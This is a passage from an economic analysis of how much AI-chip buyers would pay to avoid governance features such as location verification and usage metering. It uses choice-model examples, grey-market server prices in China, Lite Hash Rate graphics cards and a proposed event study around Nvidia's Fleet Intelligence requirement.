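Researchers usually analyse the answers with a logit model. The model gives each chip a utility, which is the sum of its attributes' contributions plus a random term for everything the researcher can't observe. Suppose the survey produces these coefficients (all invented):

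| Change in the chip | Effect on utility |
|---|---|
| Each 1% added to the price | −0.08 |
| Location verification | −0.40 |
| Workload metering | −1.20 |
| Each extra month of waiting | −0.10 |
| Each 1% loss of speed | −0.05 |

If *V*(A) and *V*(B) are the sums for two chips, then among buyers who choose one of them, the share that chooses A is

exp(*V*(A)) / [exp(*V*(A)) + exp(*V*(B))].

In the task above, chip A loses 0.40 for the location check and 0.40 for the four-month wait, for a total of −0.80. Chip B loses 0.80 for its higher price and 0.10 for one month's wait, for a total of −0.90. The model therefore predicts that about 52% will choose A. To estimate the coefficients, software searches for the values that make the respondents' actual choices most probable.

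The usual formula for willingness to pay is minus the feature's coefficient divided by the price coefficient. For location verification, this gives −(−0.40) ÷ (−0.08) = −5, which means that buyers want a chip with the feature to be 5% cheaper. Willingness to pay to avoid a feature, *w*, has the opposite sign, so it is 5% of the price for location verification and 1.20 ÷ 0.08 = 15% for metering. On a $30,000 chip, these come to $1,500 and $4,500.

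We can check the first figure by comparing a chip with the location check at list price to a chip without it at 5% more. Both have a utility of −0.40, so the model predicts that buyers will split evenly between them.

The same division gives the loss of speed or the delay that buyers would accept to avoid a feature. Location verification lowers buyers' utility as much as an 8% loss of speed or a four-month wait. These figures are worth reporting alongside *w* because the German cloud surveys suggest that some firms would accept a delay more readily than a higher price.

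The coefficients of different groups can't be compared directly, because their size depends on how consistently people answer as well as on what they prefer. If government buyers had the same preferences as neoclouds but chose less consistently, all of their coefficients would be closer to zero. For example, their price coefficient might be −0.04 and their location coefficient −0.20, both half the size of the neoclouds'. Their *w* would still be 5%, because it is the ratio of the two coefficients.

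This model makes two simplifications that matter for governance features. The first is that each extra 1% on the price lowers the buyer's utility by the same amount. Tukiainen and colleagues found that officials strongly avoided unexpectedly high prices but did little to seek out low ones. A chip buyer may likewise care little about a surcharge that fits the budget and a lot about one that exceeds it. Suppose the budget covers prices up to 5% above list, and each extra 1% lowers utility by 0.04 up to that point and by 0.16 beyond it. Then *w* is 6.25% for location verification and 11.25% for metering, instead of 5% and 15%. The researcher can test for this by estimating a separate coefficient for each price level.

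The other simplification is to add up the costs of separate features, which gives a chip with both features a *w* of 20%. The managers in Goebel and colleagues' survey would pay an average of 0.91% to 1.25% more for independent accreditation on any one of the four standards. These premiums add up to 4.20%, but the managers would pay only 2.59% more for accreditation on all four. Chip buyers may behave similarly, because a firm that already has to connect its machines to an outside server for location checks may mind the second report less than the first. A survey should therefore include some chips with both features.

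Hypothetical bias remains a problem, since nobody buys a chip at the end of the survey.

### How certain the estimate is

Both numbers in the ratio are estimates, and an error in the price coefficient affects every *w* in the study. Suppose the standard errors are 0.10 for location verification, 0.15 for metering and 0.02 for price, and that the errors are unrelated.

| Feature | Estimated *w* | 95% interval if the price coefficient were exact | 95% interval allowing for its error |
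|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | 5% | 2.5% to 7.5% | 2.3% to 10.9% |
| Workload metering | 15% | 11.3% to 18.7% | 9.2% to 30.3% |

The intervals in the last column come from Fieller's method, a standard technique for ratios. They extend further above the estimates than below them because dividing by a price coefficient close to zero gives a large *w*. If the true price coefficient is −0.12, *w* for metering falls from 15% to 10%, but if it is −0.04, *w* doubles to 30%. In dollars, the interval for metering runs from about $2,800 to $9,100 per chip.

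Many studies use a simpler approximation called the delta method, which produces a symmetrical interval. For location verification, it gives 1.5% to 8.5%, which makes high values look less plausible than they are. If the standard error of the price coefficient rose above about 0.041, the price effect would no longer differ significantly from zero, and Fieller's interval for *w* would have no upper limit.

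More respondents would narrow the interval, and so would a wider range of prices, as long as buyers find the highest ones believable.

### Finding different types of buyer

The model so far gives every buyer the same coefficients and treats differences between them as chance, so it can't show whether an average *w* of 5% comes from most buyers or from a small minority.

A mixed logit model lets the coefficients vary between buyers, following a distribution whose shape the researcher chooses. Suppose the location coefficient follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.60, while everyone's price coefficient is −0.08. The average *w* is still 5%, but about a quarter of buyers have a negative *w*, meaning that they would pay to have the feature, and a tenth have a *w* of roughly 15% or more. The share with a negative *w* depends on the chosen distribution. If it allows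 only negative location coefficients, the model will estimate that no buyer wants the feature, whatever buyers chose in the survey.

A latent-class model instead assumes that buyers fall into a small number of groups, each with its own coefficients. The researcher doesn't sort the buyers beforehand. Software estimates the size and preferences of the groups together, and the researcher tries different numbers of groups and keeps the one that fits best after a penalty for complexity. The result might be:

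| | 80% of buyers | 20% of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Price coefficient, per 1% | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Location verification coefficient | −0.10 | −0.84 |
| *w* | 1% | 21% |

The average is again 5%, although neither group's *w* is close to that. Most of these buyers would hardly notice a mandate, while the rest might work hard to get around it or switch to another supplier.

The model also gives the probability that a particular buyer belongs to each group. Suppose a buyer chooses three times between a governed chip at list price and an ungoverned one at 10% more, and picks the ungoverned chip each time. That raises the probability that the buyer belongs to the smaller group from 20% to 70%.

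Goebel and colleagues found that the average manager would pay 2.59% more for a supplier with full accreditation than for one that had only signed a contract promising to meet the standards. But only 19 of the 59 managers (32.2%) would pay even 1% more. A minority who cared much less about price accounted for most of the average premium. They estimated these figures using hierarchical Bayes, which calculates coefficients for each respondent but pulls them towards the group average, because a few choices give little information about any one person.

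The 2.59% average may also be too precise. If two-thirds of the managers would pay less than 1%, the other third must be willing to pay about 6% or more on average to produce it. But no manager saw a premium above 5%, so the average seems to depend partly on extending the estimated price effect beyond the tested range. The 32.2% figure doesn't depend on that extrapolation. For chips, too, the share of buyers who would pay a given surcharge is likely to be more reliable than the average *w*.

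### When the buyer is an organisation

A survey respondent may not be able to speak for the company, because the head of infrastructure, the procurement officer, the security chief and a lawyer may all be involved in a large chip order. Goebel and colleagues found managers from the same department of the same firm on opposite sides of their split. If the procurement officer's *w* is 2% and the security chief's is 20%, the average of 11% matches neither, and what the company would pay depends on who makes the final decision.

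The researcher could have the people who would make the purchasing decision complete the tasks together. This comes closest to a real purchase, but it is expensive, and large companies may refuse. A cheaper option is to survey two or three people at each firm separately, then ask how the firm settled its last disagreement.

Procurement officers also spend their employer's money, which can bias *w* in either direction depending on how the employer rewards them. Goebel and colleagues note that companies often tie purchasing managers' pay to savings, which may make these managers more sensitive to price than the company as a whole. The officials in Tukiainen and colleagues' survey, however, reported few financial incentives and considerable freedom.

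In the invented example, suppose a price coefficient of −0.08 reflects the company's interests. An officer with a savings bonus might answer as if it were −0.16, which cuts *w* for location verification to 2.5%. An official with no stake in the budget might answer as if it were −0.04, which raises *w* to 10%. The dislike of location verification is the same in all three cases, so *w* changes only because the price coefficient does.

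One partial remedy is to ask respondents both what they would choose themselves and what their organisation would want. Tukiainen and colleagues compared officials' own preferences with what they saw as their office's interests, and found that the two largely matched. This is reassuring for surveys of public computing centres, although the study relied on the officials' own accounts of what their offices want.

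Vetoes are a bigger problem for the logit model, which assumes that a low enough price can make up for any drawback. A security department that forbids any connection to an outside server won't allow one for a 15% discount. If the researcher surveys only procurement officers, who may not know the rule, the results will overstate how acceptable the governed chip is. Suppose officers split evenly between a metered chip at list price and an unmetered one at 15% more, but security staff would block the metered chip at 30% of the firms in each group. Then only 35% of all the firms would buy the metered chip.

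It is better to ask security and legal staff first whether they would allow each feature at any price, and then to estimate *w* only for firms that would. Researchers should separately report the share of firms that would refuse, because including them in the average can produce a *w* larger than any buyer could pay.

The small number of large buyers also limits what these experiments can show. A sample of 40 neoclouds might contain only two that resell chips to China, too few for a latent-class model to identify as a group. Giving those two firms more choice tasks would reveal more about them, but nothing about other resellers. The largest firms also negotiate their own prices, so the survey should express surcharges as a percentage of what each firm last paid. If a handful of companies buy most of the chips, interviewing each of them at length may be more useful than adding dozens of small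 buyers to the sample.

The gaps would be hard to fill by guessing a firm's preferences from its public profile. Goebel and colleagues tested 26 personal and company characteristics one at a time, and a firm's size, industry and public commitment to the standards did not predict which managers would pay. The clearest link was between a culture of obedience to authority and a lower willingness to pay. Even that result needs confirmation, because the study had 59 respondents and ran so many tests.

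A survey of chip buyers might also go out of date quickly. *A Conjoint Approach to Understanding Software as a Service (SaaS) Adoption Decisions* (2024) repeated a 2009 experiment on how organisations decide whether to outsource software, and reported that one factor in the decision had shifted. Governance features are much newer, and buyers' opinions could change after the first audit or security flaw.

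### What consumers would pay for control over data

The experiments on purchasing managers and officials did not cover control over data, and the nearest evidence on that comes from consumers. Prince and Wallsten (2025), in *Do people around the world care where their data are stored?*, ran choice experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Italy, India and France. Respondents chose between privacy arrangements for a bank, a health app, a smart home device, a smartphone or a social media account. Each arrangement combined a monthly payment to the respondent, of up to $4.25 in the American version, with a rule that the company could share certain data with nobody, with domestic third parties only, or with foreign ones as well.

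An earlier working paper, Prince and Wallsten (2023), describes the design in detail. The researchers asked a survey company for 325 completed surveys for each service in each country, or 11,375 in total. Software produced 80 questions, and each respondent answered ten of them, choosing among four options each time.

Prince and Wallsten measured the premium people wanted for allowing data sharing abroad as well as at home. A premium of 20%, for example, would mean that someone who wants $2.00 a month to allow domestic sharing wants $2.40 to allow both. The premium differed significantly from zero in only 22 of 175 combinations of country, service and type of data. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about nine.

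Nearly all of the 22 concerned bank balances, facial images, home addresses or phone numbers, and none concerned the location of a person's phone. People were also especially reluctant to share those four kinds of data within their own country. Eight of the 22 came from British respondents and none from Indian respondents. Including China and Russia among the foreign recipients made no clear difference in five of the countries, but people in Japan and South Korea tended to prefer including them.

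Prince and Wallsten conclude that people place little or no value on keeping data in their own country. That may be slightly too strong, because a result can also fail to reach significance when the estimate is imprecise. The estimate for each combination uses only about 325 people, and the premium is a ratio of two coefficients, so it has the same weakness as *w*. Still, if consumers cared a great deal about national borders, a survey of this size would probably have shown more evidence of it.

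A 2014 conjoint study, *Understanding the Benefit Structure of Cloud Storage*, asked 340 participants to choose between storage services for their personal files. The researchers sorted participants into three groups by how much they cared about price, capacity, accessibility and the encryption mechanism. The groups also differed in how concerned they were about privacy and how risky they thought such services were. Encryption matters here because it can stop the provider from reading a customer's files, depending on who holds the key. The study supports the idea that an average can hide large differences in buyers' views on privacy.

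These results may not apply to chip buyers, because firms would probably pay more than consumers to keep control of their data. A company often holds other people's data and may have signed contracts that forbid it to disclose anything about its work, so it could lose a customer over even a small leak. It also has specialists who can read the technical documents and find out what a feature reports, whereas a consumer may never think about where an app stores data.

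But firms might also pay less. Fleet Intelligence records temperatures and power draw, which a company's security staff might consider harmless. Prince and Wallsten asked about sharing data with third parties, not with a foreign government that can audit the owner or a supplier whose goodwill the owner needs. Goebel and colleagues also warn against using figures from consumer studies, partly because a purchasing manager can lose their job over a bad purchase. The consumer studies of ethical labels they reviewed found premiums from 2.4% for chocolate to 48.1% for coffee, so it would be hard to know which to use.

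### What the choices reveal about motives

A standard design with several governance features gives some clues to buyers' motives, because buyers with different motives should dislike different features. A reseller that ships chips to China should object most to location verification, while a developer training a secret model should object most to metering. If the survey also covered offline licensing, a national computing centre worried about foreign control should object most to that.

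These patterns overlap, however. A defence contractor with a secret site might object to location checks as strongly as the reseller does. A Malaysian cloud company could pass every location check by keeping its chips where it said it would, while renting them to a customer banned under the export controls. That company would worry about metering, as the developer does.

Buyers who always choose the ungoverned chip, whatever its price, would be the hardest group to interpret. They could be smugglers, protesters or lawful firms whose security staff have a veto. The model would estimate a price coefficient close to zero and a huge *w* for all of them, and a latent-class model might well group them together.

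Extra questions would help explain the choices of lawful buyers, though smugglers would still hide their motive. The cloud-storage study linked its groups to people's concerns about privacy, and a chip survey could ask about trade secrets, fear of foreign control and the cost of installing updates.

A survey can also break the feature into parts. Eggers, Beke and colleagues (2023), in *The Market for Privacy*, varied how companies collect, store and use consumers' data, how openly they explain this, and how much control they give customers. All five mattered to consumers, even when better privacy meant a higher price. A chip survey could vary the terms of metering in a similar way. If buyers' *w* fell from 15% to 5% once the chipmaker offered to install the software and pay for any outages, most of their objection would be operational. If it fell by that much when the chip reported only a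 monthly total, buyers may have been worried about revealing when they train their models. But a company with a banned customer might also prefer a monthly total, because it would be easier to explain away.

In the standard design, every governed chip reports to the same American chipmaker, so the coefficient for metering combines buyers' dislike of being monitored at all with their dislike of being monitored by Americans. To estimate the two separately, the researcher would also have to vary who receives the reports.

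## Price gaps between restricted and unrestricted hardware

Surveys and choice experiments depend on what buyers say, while market prices are revealed-preference evidence, meaning evidence of what people actually chose or paid. Buyers can't exaggerate in a market without spending money. If chips with a governance feature sell for less than chips without it, the gap should provide some information about *w*, the most a buyer would pay to avoid the feature. However, no two AI chips on the market appear to differ only in a governance feature, so every available comparison needs some adjustment.

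### When a price gap equals willingness to pay

Suppose dealers sell a governed chip for $30,000 and an ungoverned one for $30,600. Buyers who would pay more than $600 to avoid the governance features will take the ungoverned chip, and those who would pay less will take the governed one. The price gap therefore equals the amount that the marginal buyer, who is indifferent between the two chips, would pay to avoid the features.

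The price gap between restricted and unrestricted chips shows what buyers would pay to avoid the restriction only if the chips are otherwise identical and anyone can buy either one at the advertised price. AI chips often don't meet the second condition, because Nvidia decides which customers get scarce models first. If the governed chip arrives next week and the ungoverned one in nine months, a buyer in a hurry will take the governed chip even if they strongly dislike the feature.

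The gap also depends on how many ungoverned chips are on sale, even if buyers' opinions stay the same. In the invented survey of 500 buyers, 30% would pay at least $600 to avoid the feature and 4% would pay at least $3,000. Suppose each buyer needs one chip. If 30% of the chips on sale are ungoverned, the 30% of buyers who dislike the feature most buy them, and the gap settles at about $600. If only 4% are ungoverned, the gap is about $3,000. If the maker offered unlimited numbers of both versions at the same price, the gap would be zero, although many buyers would have paid hundreds of dollars to avoid the feature.

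A large price gap between governed and ungoverned chips can mean that ungoverned chips are rare, even if few buyers care about the governance feature. To estimate how much buyers would pay on average to avoid the feature, an analyst would need to see the gap at several levels of supply.

### Adjusting for other differences

When products differ in several ways at once, economists often use a hedonic regression, a statistical model that explains a product's price by its characteristics. For AI chips it might be:

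ln(price) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(speed) + *b*₂ ln(memory) + *b*₃ warranty + *g* governed + *m* + error.

"ln" is the natural logarithm. "Warranty" is 1 for chips with a warranty, "governed" is 1 for chips with governance features, and both are otherwise 0. The term *m* has a separate value for each combination of month and country, so it accounts for anything that moves all prices together in that month and country, such as a shortage.

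If the coefficient of interest, *g*, is −0.05, a governed chip sells for about 4.9% less than an ungoverned chip with the same speed, memory and warranty in the same month and country. If the governed chip sells for $30,000, the equivalent ungoverned chip would sell for about $31,540, so the marginal buyer's *w* would be about $1,540.

Leaving out a relevant characteristic can reverse the result. Suppose a warranty raises the log price by 0.10, and governed chips are 60 percentage points more likely to have one. If the analyst omits the warranty, the estimate of *g* includes an extra 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 that is due to the warranty. The estimate rises from −0.05 to +0.01, and buyers who dislike the governance feature appear to want it. This is a realistic danger because grey-market chips usually come without the maker's support.

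The model also needs governed and ungoverned chips that are otherwise similar. Fleet Intelligence, for example, can cryptographically check only newer chip generations. If every governed chip in the data is also one of the newest, the regression can't separate buyers' dislike of monitoring from the appeal of a newer chip.

Resale prices are also unlikely to show what buyers think of Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid describes it as an open-source program that runs on the server, so a new owner who is not subject to Nvidia's requirement can choose not to install it. A used B300 should then sell for the same price whether or not its previous owner enrolled it. Location verification built into the chip's firmware would stay with the chip, so resale prices could reflect what buyers think of it.

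### B300 servers in China

The most widely reported price gap is for servers with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The United States bars their sale to China, so Chinese buyers turn to the grey market, where goods are resold outside the maker's authorised channels.

According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the Chinese price rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026, while the American price rose from about $500,000 to $550,000. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reported that the Chinese price had passed 8 million yuan by June, but gave an American price of only about $400,000. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported prices of $2.8 million in China and about $600,000 abroad in early November.

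The December figure comes from a South China Morning Post report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Three Chinese resellers told the newspaper that the price had held at around 22 million yuan for several weeks, up from about 15 million a few months earlier. The newspaper also cited American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on a Washington Post investigation, gives $500,000 to $600,000 instead.

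The table converts Chinese prices at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Price in China | US or foreign price | Premium in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $571,000 | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | $1.00 million | $550,000 | 82% |
| June 2026 | $1.14 million | $400,000 | 186% |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 367% |
| Early December 2026, lower US prices | $3.14 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 424% to 529% |
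| Early December 2026, higher US prices | $3.14 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 162% to 308% |

An analyst who took the November figure from one source and the December figure from another could conclude that the premium fell, even though the Chinese price rose. Using $550,000 throughout would give premiums of 4%, 82%, 108%, 409% and 471%. Some of the disagreement probably arises because servers with the same eight chips can have different processors, memory, storage and network equipment. A hedonic regression could adjust for these differences, but only with the full specification of each server.

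The exchange rate mainly affects the first figure. The sources' own conversions imply rates between about 6.8 and 7.3 yuan to the dollar, which would put the late-2025 premium between 10% and 18%. If the Chinese quotes include 13% value-added tax, the tax alone could account for almost all of the premium.

These are mostly asking prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* relays warnings that many online sellers may be middlemen or scammers. But Bloomberg, as cited by Freedom Bunker, found that a Shanghai bank had lent $14 million against a rack of 72 closely related chips, which is some evidence that people take such values seriously. The loan comes to about $194,000 per chip, more than a B300's share of even the most expensive American server. The rack contains other costly equipment, so the comparison is rough.

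#### What the premium pays for

The B300's built-in functions don't appear to have changed in a way that could explain the rise. Fleet Intelligence became compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, but neither a Chinese buyer of a smuggled server nor an American buyer has to run it. The premium is therefore a price difference between two ungoverned servers, and avoiding the feature directly accounts for little or none of it.

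Lost support should make the premium smaller. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service for diverted systems, and a server without repair service is worth less. Bloomberg traced the Shanghai rack through a public warranty database, so a smuggler may also give up the warranty partly to avoid detection.

Legal risk raises the price of smuggled hardware because smugglers want compensation for the chance of prison. It presumably also lowers what buyers would pay, since The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. The sellers' risk increased in March 2026, when US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro. The Next Web (2026) identifies the arrest as the turning point in prices.

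Scarcity seems to explain most of the rise. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 chip roughly tripled in price between late 2025 and mid-2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan. Many A100s were presumably in China already, so their sellers didn't need to smuggle them in. Over the same period, Chinese customs officers were holding up even chips that both governments had approved.

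The export ban alone does not produce a premium. During the Biden administration, GZERO Media cited a Financial Times report that Chinese data centres rented out servers with eight A100s, which were then under export controls, for $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States.

In late 2025, the ban and the loss of Nvidia's support were already in place, but the gap was only about $71,000 per server. If their combined effect hasn't changed, it accounts for no more than 3% of the December gap of about $2.6 million, or 6% using TechSpot's lower American price. The rest must come from scarcity and higher legal risk since then, and prices alone don't show how much each contributes. The separate effects of the ban and lost support could be larger than their combined effect, because lost support and buyers' fear of sanctions would offset some of what smugglers charge for their risk.

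Rental prices suggest that buyers may also be paying for expected shortages. In April, Chinese customers paid up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent a B300 server for a year, or about $4.65 per chip per hour. Liquid Compute's rental index stood at $4.55 in November 2025 and was rising, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The contracts differ, so the comparison is rough, but renters in China seem to have paid little or no premium in April, while buyers paid 82% more. Someone who expects chips to become harder to get has a reason to buy one now, since its resale value would rise.

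#### What the premium means for a smuggler

The premium gives a ceiling on *w* for resellers who smuggle servers into China. A reseller in Malaysia, for example, might be choosing between a governed and an ungoverned server to send there. If the governance feature reliably prevented the shipment, the governed server would be worth only its local price. The reseller's *w* would then be the Chinese price minus both the local price and the cost of smuggling.

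In late 2025 the price difference was about $8,900 per chip. By December 2026, using the higher American prices, Freedom Bunker put the difference at $225,000 to $280,000, before subtracting bribes, freight and the risk of prison. The most a smuggler might pay to avoid an effective location check therefore rose at least 25-fold in about a year, without any change in the check. A survey or experiment that measured smugglers' *w* in 2025 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2026.

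The true figure could be much lower, because a location check may not prevent the shipment. Under the Chip Security Act, a diverted chip would keep working, and a reseller who closes their company and disappears might not care if someone later discovers that the chip is missing.

### Chips with reduced performance

Nvidia responded to the first American export rules by modifying its A100 and H100 chips and selling them in China under new names, as Fortune (2023) recounts. The H800, the Chinese version of the H100, did AI calculations almost as fast but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the rate. The United States restricted the modified chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. Fortune (2025) cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20 as well.

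A permanent cut in speed is not a governance feature, because no outside party verifies, limits or records anything after the sale. The prices of slowed and full-speed chips could still show how much buyers will pay for performance, which an analyst needs to know before estimating the effect of anything else on price.

Reuters reported in early 2024 that Chinese distributors were asking about 1.4 million yuan for a server with eight H20s. Servers with eight H800s had sold for about 2 million yuan when they came out a year earlier. The H20 server was thus 30% cheaper, although an H20 has only about 15% of the H800's speed at the arithmetic used to train models. If speed were the only difference, these prices would imply that doubling a chip's speed raises its price by 14%.

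But the H20 also has more memory than the H800 (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and can read it faster. This makes it well suited to running trained models, which often depends more on memory than on computing speed. A regression that included speed but ignored memory would seriously underestimate what buyers will pay for speed. The H20 and H800 prices also come from different years, between which both the rules and the competition from Chinese chipmakers changed.

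Comparing reduced chips with full versions inside China again means relying on grey-market prices. In July 2025 DIGITIMES reported that racks with eight B200s, the B300's predecessor, sold there for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the standard price. The United States had recently eased its restrictions on the H20, so some buyers evidently preferred a smuggled B200 to a legal H20. But the B200 is a generation newer and far faster, which is enough to explain their choice.

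Politics also affected demand for the H20. TechSpot reports that Beijing urged companies to avoid the chip, which would lower its price whatever individual firms thought of it. Fear of hidden functions could have contributed to that policy, but a firm with this fear has as much reason to distrust a smuggled B200, so the price gap between the two chips would not reveal that fear.

Prices for legal and smuggled chips have risen together. Downing reports that the price of the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia makes to comply with the export rules, doubled in China. When all Nvidia chips are scarce, the price gap between any two depends heavily on which is harder to get that month.

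A cleaner test would require the restricted and unrestricted versions of a chip to be on sale in the same country at the same time, with enough of each for anyone who wanted one. The H800 and H20 never met these conditions, because Nvidia designed them for a market where it could not legally sell the unrestricted version.

### Lite Hash Rate graphics cards

Gaming cards are a closer match. In 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency earned by performing huge numbers of calculations. Nvidia responded with Lite Hash Rate (LHR) cards, which detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed roughly in half but ran games as well as before.

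The limit first appeared on the RTX 3060 in February 2021. From late May, Nvidia added it to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, but people could still buy the original versions second-hand. Buyers could therefore choose between two versions of the same model that differed mainly in whether they limited one use. The limit resembles offline licensing more than location verification because it made the card less capable.

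For a miner, *w* was the income lost to the limit over the card's remaining working life. If an original card earned $4 a day and an LHR card $2, a miner who expected to use the card for 400 days would pay up to $800 extra for the original. A gamer who never mined would pay nothing extra.

Several events then changed what the limit cost miners:

| Event | Predicted *w* for this miner |
|---|---|
| LHR cards mine at half speed, mid-2021 | $800 |
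| New software restores about 70% of full speed, August 2021 | $480 |
| Software restores full speed, May 2022 | $0 |
| Ethereum mining ends, September 2022 | $0 |

These figures hold the other assumptions fixed, but mining income rose and fell with the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Miners also knew that Ethereum planned to end mining, although the date kept moving, so they would have expected fewer days of income.

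Sellers advertised original cards as "non-LHR" to charge more, but no published study appears to have followed the resale prices of matched cards through all these events. Someone could still do so using records of completed online auctions, since sellers often named the version in their listings. Such a study would help test whether price gaps track *w* when the cost of a limit is known.

The study would have to separate the effects of two events in the same week of May 2022. Software that fully defeated the limit appeared, and the Terra cryptocurrency collapsed, dragging down the price of ether. Both events should have narrowed the price gap, but a one-third fall in mining income would reduce it by about a third, while removing the limit should eliminate it. If the gap vanished within days, the software was probably responsible.

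Prices after Ethereum mining ended in September 2022 would provide a check, because the limit no longer mattered and any remaining gap must have had another cause. Buyers might have paid less for original cards because those were more likely to have run day and night for months in a mining rig. If originals then sold for $20 less than LHR cards, an earlier premium of $300 would imply that miners valued the absence of the limit at about $320. This correction assumes that buyers were equally worried about worn-out cards before and after mining ended, which is doubtful because miners sold their cards in large numbers when it ended.

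A buyer's *w* also can't exceed the cost of defeating the feature, as LHR shows. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from the RTX 3060. Once free software did the same for other cards, miners had no reason to pay extra for an original card without the limit. For AI chips, a reseller with a margin of $225,000 per chip would have a strong incentive to find such a method, and spreading its cost over thousands of chips could make the cost per chip low.

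### Prices around the Fleet Intelligence requirement

An event study estimates an event's effect on prices by comparing prices before and after it, allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. Other events in November 2026 would complicate such a study of the Fleet Intelligence requirement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early November | Nvidia makes the tool a condition of partner status in Southeast Asia and sets a 51% non-Chinese quota for cloud partners |
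| 12 November | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department announces its remote-access rule |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
| By 26 November | Nvidia stops server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and thousands of B300s come up for resale |
| 30 November | Nvidia extends the Fleet Intelligence requirement to all foreign neoclouds |

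The remote-access rule was probably the biggest shock. Chinese firms had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. According to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, the rule requires a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres also need a licence to serve Chinese companies. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* says operators have 90 days to comply, so the rule's effects may continue into February 2027. Nvidia called its halt in shipments to its partners temporary, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

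Data centres that had bought chips for Chinese customers suddenly needed new customers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, blamed the rule, and one seller had told his company the same. An analyst who compared prices at the beginning and end of November could easily mistake the effect of this surplus for buyers' dislike of Fleet Intelligence.

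The analyst would also have to choose which prices to use. Liquid Compute's index for renting a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, but the company's chief executive told Bloomberg that prices had already begun to fall in October, before any of these events. Freedom Bunker cites reports that multi-year rental rates for some advanced chips fell by 30 to 40% within weeks, but notes that other rental indices had not fallen.

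#### Choosing a control group

To remove the effects of other events, the study would need a control group of operators that experienced them but didn't have to use Fleet Intelligence. The main candidates look like this:

| Operators | Fleet Intelligence requirement | Licence to import chips |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign neoclouds in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| US-headquartered neoclouds in Malaysia | No | No |
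| German neoclouds without Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| Neoclouds in the United States | No | No |

German and American neoclouds are a useful pair to compare because they differ only in whether they are subject to the tool requirement. Comparing the two groups in Malaysia would not help, because they differ in both the tool requirement and import licensing, so the effect of the tool could not be isolated. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* confirms that US-headquartered companies are exempt from the import licences.

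The analyst would calculate the change in German prices and subtract the change in American prices, a method called difference-in-differences. If German neoclouds cut their hourly rates by 4% and American ones by 3%, the estimated effect of the requirement would be a drop of 1 percentage point. This assumes that the two groups' prices would otherwise have moved together, which the analyst can check by comparing their prices in the months before the requirement.

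Selecting German firms without Chinese customers is essential. In its 30 November announcement, Nvidia also said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), so any foreign neocloud with Chinese customers faced two new requirements on the same day. Some operators in Europe have such customers, and the investment bank Natixis thinks the rules could affect ByteDance's data centres in Finland.

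Asian data centres have been offering spare capacity to customers in the United States, which lowers prices in the American control group. If this lowers German prices less, the study will make Fleet Intelligence look less unpopular than it is, or even popular.

The A100, an older chip that Fleet Intelligence doesn't cover, offers another check. If German customers object to the tool, the price of renting an H100 in Germany should fall relative to that of an A100, and by more than it does in the United States. But this comparison would exaggerate the effect if customers switch from H100s to A100s and drive up the price of A100s.

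#### How small an effect the study could detect

The effect might be too small to detect. If operators' prices typically change by about 5% over the study period for reasons unrelated to the tool, an estimate from 30 operators in each group would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take roughly 190 operators in each group, but Liquid Compute tracks just over 200 data-centre companies in total.

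If chips are again half the cost of the service, a 1% change in the hourly price equals $600 per $30,000 chip, so even the larger study would probably fail to detect a *w* of $300.

Rental prices also partly reflect the preferences of a neocloud's customers, who may not know or care about Fleet Intelligence, rather than those of the neocloud itself. A neocloud that strongly dislikes the tool can't pass the burden on to customers who have alternatives, but it might buy fewer Nvidia chips. The number of new orders could therefore be more informative than rental prices. The halt in shipments makes orders in Southeast Asia uninformative, at least for now.

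Without a start date for the requirement, the analyst also wouldn't know exactly when to look for an effect. Prices might have changed when Nvidia made its announcement, or they might change when it sets a deadline or when the first operator fails an audit.

The remote-access rule may also have changed *w* itself, which a control group would not correct for. International Computer Concepts is an Illinois company that supplies servers to customers in Malaysia. Its head of global sales told Martin that the new licences were time-consuming, but that the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if a promise to use it helped win approval. The rule made the tool more attractive to a supplier like this one. An estimate from Southeast Asia after November 2026 would therefore be a poor guide to what buyers there would pay to avoid the tool if they didn't need licences.

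### What price gaps reveal about motives

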